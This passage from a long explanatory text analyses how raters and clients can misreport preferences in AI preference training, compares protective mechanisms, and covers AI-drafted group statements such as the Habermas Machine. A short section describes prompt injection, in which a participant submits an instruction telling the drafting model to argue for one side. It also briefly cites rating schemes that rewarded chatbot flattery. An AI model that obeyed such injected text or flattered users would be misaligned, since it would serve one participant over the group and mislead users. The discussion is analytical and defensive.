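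### Losses with real preferences

The proof shows that some set of preferences leads to this loss, but not that real raters have such preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* estimates the loss from people's actual choices in four datasets. It fits linear preferences to each person's choices and calculates how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose compared with the best policy.

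| Choices | Welfare lost | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 83% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% | 80% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 76% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | about 70% |

The food study had 19 participants. A ratio of 1/19 would mean a loss of about 95%, three times the actual loss. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, so the worst-case loss would be more than 99.9%. The loss was smaller where people agreed more.

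These figures measure welfare as the improvement over choosing at random between two options, so they aren't directly comparable with Kleine Buening and colleagues' ratio. By this measure a policy can leave people worse off than random choice, and a random dictatorship can lose all the welfare in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The four datasets contain no conflict that extreme. Even so, a 26% loss is a large sacrifice for protection against lies that raters may have no reason to tell.

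### When a lie backfires

The same paper proves that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if raters always pick the answer they prefer. This seems to contradict the ten-rater example, in which false labels raised B from 15% to 80%.

The results differ because they assume different uses of the trained model. In the paper, the model chooses between two answers at a time, drawn from the same mix of pairs as in training, with the probability that the fitted scores predict. If the ten raters' model worked this way, it would choose B in 43% of cases whether or not the four lied. Their lie would lower A's share from 50% to 37% and raise C's from 7% to 20%, so they would only hurt themselves. A chatbot can choose among all three answers, and training exaggerates the gaps between their scores, which is why the lie helps the four there. The proof is therefore more reassuring about a system that chooses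 between two kidney patients than about a chatbot.

Even in the two-answer setting, raters can gain by exaggerating if honest choices are partly random. For example, a rater who slightly prefers cautious answers might honestly pick them 60% of the time. If she supplies a tenth of the labels on every question and always picks the cautious answer, she can raise the model's rate of cautious answers by 4 percentage points. The paper proves that the model's effect on welfare is a weighted average of the effects each rater's reports would have alone. One of 2,387 equally weighted raters therefore controls about 0.04% of the result.

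One rater can do much more damage in the semicolon example because the developer adds up the raters' rewards and always gives the answer with the highest total. If two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in the totals can reverse the choice. Pooled RLHF with a high β behaves similarly, so a rater's share of the labels can understate her influence on the finished model.

### Measuring one rater's influence

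In the simplest case, N labels compare two answers, and a share p of them favours the first. The gap between the two answers' fitted scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), and flipping one label changes it by about 1/(N · p(1 − p)). If six of ten labels favour the first answer, switching one more to it raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.85. With 1,000 labels split in the same proportion, switching one raises the gap by only 0.004.

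Real reward models generalize across prompts, so a label also affects answers that its rater never saw. A developer can measure one rater's effect by retraining the model without that rater's labels and checking how everyone else's welfare changes. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism uses the same comparison to set each participant's charge.

Retraining a large model once for every rater would be very expensive. An *influence function* estimates the effect of giving one label slightly more weight, without retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models. They start with a set of comparisons whose labels they trust, and calculate

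influence of a label = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇L is the direction in which changing the model would most increase its errors on the trusted set, ∇ℓ is the same for the single label, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves. A positive number means that the label makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons. Adding up the numbers for all of one rater's labels gives a rough estimate of that rater's effect.

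To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped either 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.2% to favour more flattering ones. Influence scores were better at identifying the altered labels than GPT-4o or several standard outlier-detection methods. The researchers also used the scores to pick 100 suspicious labels from the original data, and human checkers judged 47 of them wrong.

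This shows that the method can find bad labels but not the reason they are bad. A careless rater, a strategic one and an honest one who disagrees with the trusted set can all get the same score. Whoever chooses the trusted comparisons also decides whose labels will look harmful.

Estimates for individual raters can also be very noisy. *Algorithmic Impact* split each person's choices into two random halves and used each half to estimate everyone's effect on everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 in the kidney data, with about 480 choices per person, 0.39 in the chatbot data, with 57, and 0.08 in the trolley data, with 69. A developer with only a few dozen labels from each rater would have little basis for accusing anyone of manipulation.

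### How much a rater needs to know

To gain by lying, a real rater would have to recognise when lying helps. The four raters who buried A needed to know that A was B's main rival. The fifth rater in the semicolon example needed to know that the answer she wanted contained semicolons, and roughly how much weight would be enough. Most paid raters have none of this information.

Knowing little about the other votes, however, hinders manipulation less under the Borda rule than under some other rules. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting rules, with limited information about the other votes. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda rule very successfully. They had little success against instant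 runoff, although a voter who knew every ballot could often manipulate it profitably.

Minimax and Split Cycle, both based on head-to-head votes, were the most resistant rules overall. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest, and Split Cycle ignores the weakest victory in each majority cycle. The tests used small elections, not reward fits with thousands of raters, and the networks had far more practice than any person would get. But because the standard fit follows the Borda order, the result is a reason not to rely on raters' ignorance when they have a stake in the outcome.

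An earlier version of *Algorithmic Impact* said that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots. The researchers expected it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions and the people affected openly argue about how those algorithms should behave.

### Small gains and large damage

The 1/k limit applies only to methods under which raters gain nothing by lying. This is a very strict standard when honest labels are partly random. For example, a rater who always picks the answer she slightly prefers counts as misreporting, although most people would call her consistent.

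Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, under which no rater can gain more than a small amount, ε, by misreporting. Their median-based training method has this property under extra assumptions.

Even when a rater can gain only a little by lying, she can do much more harm to others. In the semicolon example, the fifth rater's lie gained her 0.01, while the other four lost a total of 0.9999. If lying took any effort, a self-interested rater might not lie for so little, but a malicious one would. A developer who worries about sabotage therefore also needs to limit how far any one rater's labels can move the model.

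## Protecting preference training against misreporting

A developer who expects misreports can charge participants for their effect on everyone else, use the median report, limit how much of the model's behaviour any group can control, or pay raters for careful and honest work. These protections rely on different assumptions about what participants want, so one that works for corporate clients can fail badly with the public.

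### Charging clients for their effect on others

Suppose three clients share a model, and the developer can build version X or version Y. The versions are worth these amounts to them, in thousands of euros:

| Client | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | 3 |

Y has the higher total, 7 against 6, so an efficient developer builds Y. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism then charges each client the amount by which its presence lowers the total value the others get. Without the first client, the developer would still build Y, so the first client pays nothing. Without the second client, X would win by 6 to 3, so the second client pays the 3 that the other two lose when the developer builds Y instead. By the same reasoning, the third client pays 2.

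The first client could make X win, 8 to 7, by claiming that X is worth 8. But it would then have to pay 7, the value the other two lose, for something worth 6. The second client can't reduce its charge by understating its value, because the charge depends only on what the others report. If it claimed that Y was worth only 2, the developer would build X, and the client would lose a version worth 4 that would have cost it 3.

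The same argument works for any number of clients and versions. After paying, a client is left with its own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that its report can't affect. The client therefore wants the developer to maximise the sum of those values, and the developer does so if the client reports its own value honestly.

Clients can still defeat the mechanism by working together. If the second and third clients both claim that Y is worth 7, the developer would still build Y if either one were removed, so neither pays anything. The first client could do something similar alone by registering under two names and claiming a value of 8 under each. X would win by 16 to 7, and would still win if either name were removed, so the client would get X for nothing. The developer needs to know who its clients are and whether they talk to each other.

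The charges also deter only clients who mind paying them. A competitor who wanted to spoil the model for the other two might be willing to pay 7 to do it.

### Applying the charges to fine-tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt these charges to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company then trains the model to maximise

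w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ − penalty

where wᵢ is the size of group i, vᵢ is the average score that group i's reward model gives to the trained model's answers, and the penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The company rescales the reward models so that, for example, every group's favourite answer scores 1.

Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If it gives its least favourite answer a score above zero, it does better by reporting a lower score for that answer, whatever the other groups report. Like the hospitals that exaggerated their requests for caution, it can therefore lie without knowing anything about the others.

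For example, suppose two groups of equal size judge two answers that the base model gives equally often. The first group values them at 1 and 0.5, and the second at 0.5 and 1. If both groups are honest, the trained model gives each answer half the time, and each group gets an average value of 0.75. If the first group instead claims to value the second answer at 0, and the company trains on the summed scores with β = 4, the model gives the first answer 88% of the time. The first group then gets 0.94 and the second 0.56.

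Each group then pays a charge equal to the difference between the best result the other groups could have had without it and the result they actually get, counting the training penalty in both.

| First group's report | Its value from the model | Its charge | What it has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Claims the second answer is worthless | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Sun and colleagues prove that the mechanism is strategyproof against lies about both rewards and group size, and that it never leaves an honest group worse off than if it had no model and paid nothing. The company has little freedom to set other prices because, with the usual training penalties, any other strategyproof payment rule can only add to a group's bill an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. The charges may therefore bring in far less than the training cost, and adding a large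 fixed fee could drive some groups away.

The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on two tasks. In the first, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one group cared more about a summary's general quality and the other about its faithfulness to the original. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. One group either inflated its size or exaggerated how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies got the group a model it liked better, but after paying the charges, it was best off reporting honestly in every case.

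The groups in these tests were reward models, and the company chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one each time. The experiments are good evidence that lying in simple ways can benefit a group, but they don't show whether real clients would lie or could calculate the charges.

The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation. To find out how the other groups would have fared without a given group, the company has to train another model without it, so three hospitals require four training runs and a thousand clients require 1,001. The company could instead compare the final model with versions saved during the same training run, which takes almost no extra computation but loses the strict guarantee. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the company owing money to some groups.

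If the reward scores the company uses are wrong by at most ε, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying, so small errors are a minor problem. A bigger difficulty is that the mechanism subtracts payments from satisfaction, so someone has to decide how many euros a point of reward is worth. The mechanism also works only when the company maximises a sum, so it doesn't cover training that tries to help the worst-off group as much as possible.

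### Using medians instead of averages

Using the median would give the three hospitals no reason to misreport, without charging anyone. The same applies to five raters who want caution levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 5, but if the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.4 while the median stays at 5.

This protection depends on single-peaked preferences over one question, while a reward model has many weights and the developer has to estimate them from noisy labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea with an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.) It has four steps:

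1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels.
2. Put a margin of error around each fit. Raters who give more labels get smaller margins.
3. Take the median weight for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, this produces a range of possible medians.
4. Rate every policy by its value under the least favourable medians in that range, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

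The pessimism in the last step stops the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

The algorithm is approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that rater i can gain by misreporting is

constant · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of labels from each. The factor κᵢ is large if the pairs that rater i saw reveal little about some of the policies the developer might choose. The developer picks the pairs, so the rater can't change κᵢ. A hundred times as many labels per rater would cut the possible gain to a tenth.

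The remaining incentive to misreport comes from noise in the labels. A rater who slightly prefers warm answers may worry that a few chance labels will make her seem to dislike them, so she exaggerates her preference to be safe.

#### The hyperrectangle assumption

The guarantee holds only if the outcomes that policies can produce fill a hyperrectangle (a box with any number of dimensions), so that the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Each rater is in effect voting yes or no on each feature separately, and a false vote can only help the side she opposes.

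If features trade off against one another, a rater can gain by lying about one to get more of another. Take the earlier choice between a balanced answer, with ½ detail and ½ warmth, and a dry answer, with ¾ detail and no warmth. Three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Value of balanced answer | Value of dry answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
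| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

The median weights on detail and warmth are both 1, so the balanced answer is worth 1 and the dry one 0.75, and the developer picks the balanced answer. But if the first rater pretends not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0 and the developer picks the dry answer. She gains 0.5, while the total value for all three raters falls from 5 to 4.5. If the model could also give an answer with both ¾ detail and ½ warmth, the developer would choose that, and the first rater would have no reason to lie.

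Real answers rarely allow such free combinations. A reply can't be both complete and very short, and a refusal can't contain the instructions the user asked for. The assumption is a serious restriction, but it lets the algorithm avoid the 1/k limit on strategyproof training.

#### How much welfare the median loses

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the welfare lost when raters are honest. One part of this limit shrinks as the number of raters grows. The other part grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels each one provides, so keeping this part constant when the number of raters doubles requires four times as many labels from each. This requirement is a poor fit for ordinary preference data, in which many people each label a few dozen pairs.

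A more basic problem is that the proof of the first part assumes the median weight approaches the average as raters are added, which is only true if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average. In the Pell Grant example, reading about the grant helps users on average but slightly harms most of them, so a median rule leaves the information out no matter how many users it includes.

### Limiting how much a group can control

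A developer can limit what a lie achieves instead of trying to remove the reason to lie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose two properties for this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Let w be the share of raters who rank an answer first, and π the probability that the trained model gives that answer.

*Population-proportional alignment* requires π to be at least α · w for every answer. If α = 1, an answer that 40% of raters like best appears 40% of the time. A lower α allows more distortion, but every group's favourite must still appear sometimes.

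*Population-bounded manipulability* covers what happens if all the raters who share a favourite misreport together. Their favourite's probability must then be at most

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

so a group can make the model always give its favourite only if it includes every rater.

Random dictatorship has both properties in their strongest form, but it depends on the share of raters who rank each answer first, which a developer can't calculate from pooled comparisons. Suppose a third of raters report A > B > C, a third B > A > C and a third C > A > B. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. The results would be the same if two-thirds reported A > B > C and the rest C > B > A, even though no rater would then rank B first.

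The comparisons do give an upper limit on the share of raters who rank each answer first. If an answer wins only 40% of its comparisons with some rival, at most 40% of raters can rank it first. The limit is the answer's lowest win rate against any rival, which Kim and colleagues call u. They give each answer a probability proportional to its u.

For the ten raters, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. These add up to 1.1, so A's probability is 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%. The four raters who prefer B can again pretend that A is the worst answer:

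| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who rank it first | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ordinary training, β = 5, all honest | 84.7% | 15.3% | under 0.1% |
| Ordinary training, β = 5, four misreport | 19.4% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Proportional method, all honest | 54.5% | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Proportional method, four misreport | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |

The lie still helps them a little, unless they value A at more than 0.8 on a scale where B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. So the method isn't strategyproof. But B gains less than 4 percentage points, compared with about 65 under ordinary training.

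Kim and colleagues prove that a group's favourite cannot get a probability above u/(u + 1 − w). In this example the limit is 40%, exactly what the four raters achieved. The limit is at most (w + 1)/2, but this is a weak guarantee against small groups because it would allow a group with 10% of the raters to control up to 55% of the answers.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, misreporting by one group raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a version of the new method.

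This protection made the recommendations less popular. In the strictly proportional version, people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. Developers can adjust a setting to give widely liked answers more weight, but stronger settings bring back RLHF's weaknesses. Results were similar in a test that asked a small language model about favourite colours. The proportional model beat the original model in 62% of comparisons, while one trained by direct preference optimization beat it in 86%. The language model tests did not measure manipulation, so the evidence that the method protects against it comes from the proof and the film experiment.

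Like a lottery, the method also gives unpopular answers too often for questions such as what dose of a drug to take. Nine of the ten raters ranked C last, yet the model gives C about one time in eleven.

A limit on raters also doesn't restrict whoever supplies the answers. If someone adds an exact copy of B and the ten raters split evenly between the two versions, each version has a u of 0.4. Together they get 53% of the probability, up from 36%, without any false labels. A developer would have to merge copies before applying the method, and also stop people from opening several accounts, since fake raters increase a group's share.

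### Paying raters to read carefully

Suppose a rater earns €0.50 per label and would pay €0.20 to avoid reading two long answers. If she gets the same pay whether or not she reads them, she is better off clicking at random. The developer needs to make careless labels earn at least €0.20 less on average than careful ones.

Manyika and colleagues name three properties that a payment scheme should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. Roughly, the first means that raters can't settle on answers that require no reading, the second that honesty is a rater's best response when the other raters are honest, and the third that effort is worthwhile. They "hope to prove" that their scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, has all three.

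*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler model in more detail. A rater judges each pair of answers carefully with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, labels favour it 70% of the time when raters are always careful, and 60% of the time when they are careful on half the pairs.

Developers usually check whether a rater is careful by comparing some of her labels with an expert's. This works well for questions with a right answer, but a careful rater may disagree with an expert because their tastes differ. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters make the same choice when they see a pair again. Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert on 70% of pairs but would repeat her own choice on 90%. A rater who chooses at random would score 50% on both tests. The gap between the two raters is twice as large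 on the repeat test, so the developer needs only about a quarter as many checks to tell them apart.

The researchers then compare two ways to base pay on these checks. One gives a fixed bonus to raters whose score passes a threshold, and the other raises pay steadily with the score. Both leave the employer somewhat worse off than if it could observe effort directly. With 100 times as many checks, this loss falls to about a hundredth of its size under steadily rising pay, but only to somewhat less than a tenth under the fixed bonus. No other contract reduces the loss faster than steadily rising pay as checks are added.

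A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass a consistency test, and one who asks a chatbot to choose and copies its choice might too. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) warn in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that widespread use of language models already threatens the quality of data from paid raters. Developers should therefore also check whether a simple habit explains a rater's choices.

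### How agreement pay can punish honest minorities

Another way to check labels when there is no right answer is to compare raters with one another, a method economists call *peer prediction*. In the simplest version, a rater earns a bonus when her label matches a colleague's.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, and a rater who prefers the blunt answer knows this. If she reports her preference honestly, she earns the bonus for matching another rater 20% of the time. If she says she prefers the cautious answer, she earns it 80% of the time. If raters like her follow this incentive, their view disappears from the data, and the developer may mistake the result for a consensus. Raters could also agree to always pick the first answer and all collect the bonus without reading anything.

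*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines when paying raters for agreement encourages honesty. Raters rank several items and earn more for each pair they put in the same order as a randomly chosen colleague. Honesty is best if each rater believes, after forming her own opinion, that for each pair a colleague is more likely to agree with her than to disagree.

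This belief is reasonable if the items have a true order, raters see it with some noise, and nobody knows in advance which items are likely to be better. If two summaries differ in accuracy and the first looks more accurate to a rater, that is evidence that it is more accurate, so a colleague will probably agree. The belief isn't reasonable for the rater who prefers blunt answers, because she already knows that most people disagree with her.

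Under this scheme, honesty is best even for raters who dislike risk, because an honest rater has at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of reaching any given level of pay. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing scheme they considered offered this guarantee without strong assumptions, and that a simple way to add it often made pay reflect the quality of work less closely. In Chen and colleagues' tests on simulated rankings and real rankings of sushi, pay under their scheme reflected quality more closely than pay under the alternatives they tried.

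*Carrot and Stick* (2024), an earlier scheme for single comparisons, also relies on broad agreement about which items are better. It assumes that raters care only about their pay, but a rater with strong views on a contested topic may be willing to give up a few cents per label to promote those views.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward raters with influence instead of money. In each round, a rater states the probability that the first of two answers is better. The developer averages the raters' reports according to their weights, trains the model, and later observes which answers customers prefer. It then updates each rater's weight:

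new weight = old weight · (1 − a · average squared error)

The error is the difference between the rater's report and the customers' choice, which counts as 1 if they chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. The number a sets how fast the weights change.

Squared error penalizes exaggeration. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 · 0.3² + 0.3 · 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 100%, it is 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets a, the rate at which errors reduce a rater's weight, at about 0.12. A rater who exaggerated this much in every round would end up with about a third of the weight of an honest rater with the same beliefs.

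As the number of rounds grows, the system's predictions become on average as accurate as the best rater's. A simple average doesn't achieve this, because it gives every rater the same weight regardless of their past accuracy. Hao and Duan also show that using the median gives raters an incentive to misreport in their setting. The median protects against misreporting by raters who care about the outcome, but these raters want the developer to use their own reports, so they all move towards the number they expect to be in the middle.

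The mechanism rewards honesty only if a rater thinks customers share her tastes. Hao and Duan assume this by using one probability for both her preference and her belief about customers. The rater who prefers blunt answers knows that only 20% of customers do. If she reports her own preference with full confidence, her expected squared error is 0.80. Reporting 20% for the blunt answer lowers it to 0.16. She keeps her influence only by predicting what most customers want, so the developer gets good forecasts of customer choices but doesn't learn what she prefers.

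Customer ratings can reward flattery, as the GPT-4o episode showed, and the mechanism would then give the most weight to raters who predict this. A manipulator could also build up weight on questions she doesn't care about, then use it on the one she does. The experiments don't test for these risks, because the raters' preferences and the customers' choices were both random numbers.

### Which protection suits which participants

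| Protection | Guarantee | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges | Strategyproof | Clients value outcomes in money, use one name each and don't collude | An extra training run for each client |
| Pessimistic median | Gain from lying shrinks with more labels | Features can vary independently | Many labels per rater; strong minority interests count for little |
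| Proportional method | A group's favourite gets at most (w + 1)/2 | One account per person and no duplicate answers | Unpopular answers appear; results please fewer people |
| Pay or weight for careful, accurate work | Honesty is best if the assumptions hold | Raters want pay or influence, and broadly agree on what is better | Repeated checks; can silence minorities |

Charges suit paying clients because there are usually few of them, the developer knows who they are, and they already judge software by what it is worth in money. But if the hospitals in the earlier example disagree only about one caution level, a plain median is cheaper and requires no extra training. Charges are worth the trouble when clients differ greatly in how much they have at stake.

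Charging members of the public to influence a chatbot would favour the rich, and anyone able to open several accounts could avoid the charges, so public input needs a different protection. For a question with one dimension, such as how cautious a model should be, taking the median answer from verified people works well. For contested questions with several acceptable answers, the proportional method limits the influence of organised groups and keeps minority views in the model. It shouldn't decide factual or safety questions, where an answer that only 10% of people support may be wrong.

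The developer should pay hired raters for effort by showing them some pairs more than once and offering a bonus that rises steadily with their consistency. Bonuses for agreeing with other raters make sense for tasks such as checking whether a summary is accurate. On political or moral questions, these bonuses would reward raters for hiding disagreement, so the developer should leave them out and instead limit how many labels each rater provides per topic.

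## Running group decisions in which AI drafts the options or votes for people

The voting rules described so far choose from a fixed list of answers. A town that asks its residents what to do about traffic has no such list, and the best option may be a compromise that nobody has thought of yet. A language model can read everyone's comments, write possible compromises and estimate how much each resident would like them. The procedure usually has four steps: collecting opinions, drafting candidate statements, ranking them for each participant, and choosing a result.

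### How the Habermas Machine drafts a shared statement

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. About five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then does three things:

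1. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that try to express what the group has in common.
2. A smaller reward model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using the Bradley–Terry model.
3. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

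The system repeats this to produce several winners, which the participants rank themselves. They criticise the top-ranked statement, the system writes revised versions, and the participants rank again. Their votes therefore decide which draft wins, but only among the drafts that predicted votes have selected.

The Schulze method compares candidates head to head and uses chains of victories to settle cycles. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. In the earlier election with 23 voters, A beat B with 12 votes, B beat C with 13 and C beat A with 15. B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of 13, and A's victory over B has only 12, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, by 13 to 12, and wins. Under this method, near-copies of a statement don't split its votes, which is useful when one model writes all 16 drafts.

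### What the trials found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

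People also agreed more after discussing a question through the machine. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of the question, grew by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase.

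The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position. In a text analysis, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The main results also held in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around consensus. A group can endorse a statement because the statement avoids whatever divides its members.

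### Where participants could gain by misreporting

The reward model predicts a participant's ranking from the opinion she writes, so that opinion serves as a ballot. Suppose a resident wants to ban cars from the town centre but could live with a ban at weekends. If she writes that a weekend ban would be worse than nothing, the model will probably rank it near the bottom for her. The four raters who buried answer A did the same thing under the Borda rule. Unlike them, she has to do it before seeing any candidates, so it is harder for her to judge what will help.

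A participant could also misrepresent her views when she critiques a draft. Because revised statements gave minority views extra weight, someone who is fairly happy with a draft might pretend to disagree with it. The trials can't show whether this would work, since they measured the effect of critiques that people presumably meant.

When a language model drafts the options, a participant can try to give it instructions, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, describes a group of five discussing Scottish independence in which one member, instead of giving an opinion, submits an instruction to argue for one side. The thesis classifies such attacks by features such as their rhetorical strategy and whether a human could read them. A moderator could catch a readable instruction in a group of five, but would struggle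 to find one among 10,000 comments.

The organiser has more power over the drafts than any participant, because the organiser chooses the model and writes its instructions, and so decides which compromises people get to consider. Similarly, the chair could get any result by choosing the order of the votes between Ada, Ben and Cleo's answers.

When participants rank the drafts themselves, they can misrepresent their preferences, as in any other election. Gibbard's theorems cover procedures that involve several rounds or chance, so rearranging the steps can't remove every reason to lie. The difficulty of computing a beneficial lie is little protection when the group ranks only a handful of statements.

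In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the machine assumes people state their preferences sincerely, and that some may learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. They call for *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The machine's use of rankings may already help a little, because a system that added up how strongly people felt would reward exaggeration.

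Some of their other proposals could make misreporting easier. Reward models may poorly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, so the researchers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. This would help honest participants, but dishonest ones could use the rankings to see exactly what to change.

They also suggest a way to include 1,000 residents. The machine would find common ground within each of 100 tables of ten people, then among the ten tables in each cluster, then among the ten clusters. If each stage followed its majority, 216 people (6 × 6 × 6) seated at the right tables could decide the result, so the organiser should assign seats at random.

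*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) aims for fairness by treating each choice of the next word, or piece of a word, as a small group decision, instead of comparing finished statements. This gives a designer finer control over whose views shape the text, but the method still relies on what people report about their views.

### Giving each group its share of several statements

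The method in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) produces a short list of statements, called a slate. These statements may contradict one another, so the method does not need to find a single compromise.

Suppose a town wants five statements to represent its 100 residents, one for every 20 people. Sixty residents want to ban cars from the centre, 20 want more parking and 20 want a bus lane. If the town picked the five most popular statements, all five could be versions of the car ban. A proportional slate would have three statements for the ban, one for parking and one for the bus lane.

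The paper's guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. The method assigns 20 people to each statement. A slate violates the guarantee if at least 20 people would all give some statement, written or not, a certain rating or higher, but each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. The guarantee therefore gives any 20 people who agree a claim to a statement, but doesn't protect smaller groups.

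A slate can meet this guarantee by serving just one of the 20 people well. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, that no 20 people would all prefer the same alternative statement to the ones they were assigned, but showed that sometimes no slate can meet it.

#### Two kinds of query

The method uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement. A *generative query* writes a new statement for part of a group. With 100 people and five statements, the goal is a statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, so that at least 20 people rate it at least that highly.

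The procedure assigns this statement to the 20 people predicted to rate it highest. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

The proof that this works is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or more, but each ends up with one they rate below 5. At the start of the round in which the procedure first sets aside any of them, all 20 are still available, so the generative query could find a statement that 20 people rate at 5 or more. It must therefore return one at least that good, and the 20 people assigned to it all rate it at 5 or more. At least one of them is from the original group, which contradicts the assumption.

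#### From perfect answers to real ones

This proof assumes perfect answers from the language model. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's rating predictions for 100 US residents who had written about abortion and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time.

In a pilot in August 2024, the method turned these residents' opinions into five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for allowing it in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate the statements, and matched 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating of the matched statements was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their statement captured their view "excellently"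 or "exceptionally".

The guarantee may explain only a little of this result. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements from the same opinions, 78 people gave those statements one of the top two ratings. The method did look more proportional on another measure, the size of the largest group whose members would all have been better served by a statement on the other slate. That group had five people for the researchers' method and nine for the simple request, both well below the 20 needed for a violation.

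*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the method. The organiser sets a total word limit instead of a fixed number of statements, and larger groups get more of the words. The guarantee also weakens gradually as the language model makes mistakes. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, and the model's drafts win only 80% of the support that the best possible statement would. Then a group needs 25 members instead of 20, and at least one of them will get a statement no more than two points below the level on which they all agree.

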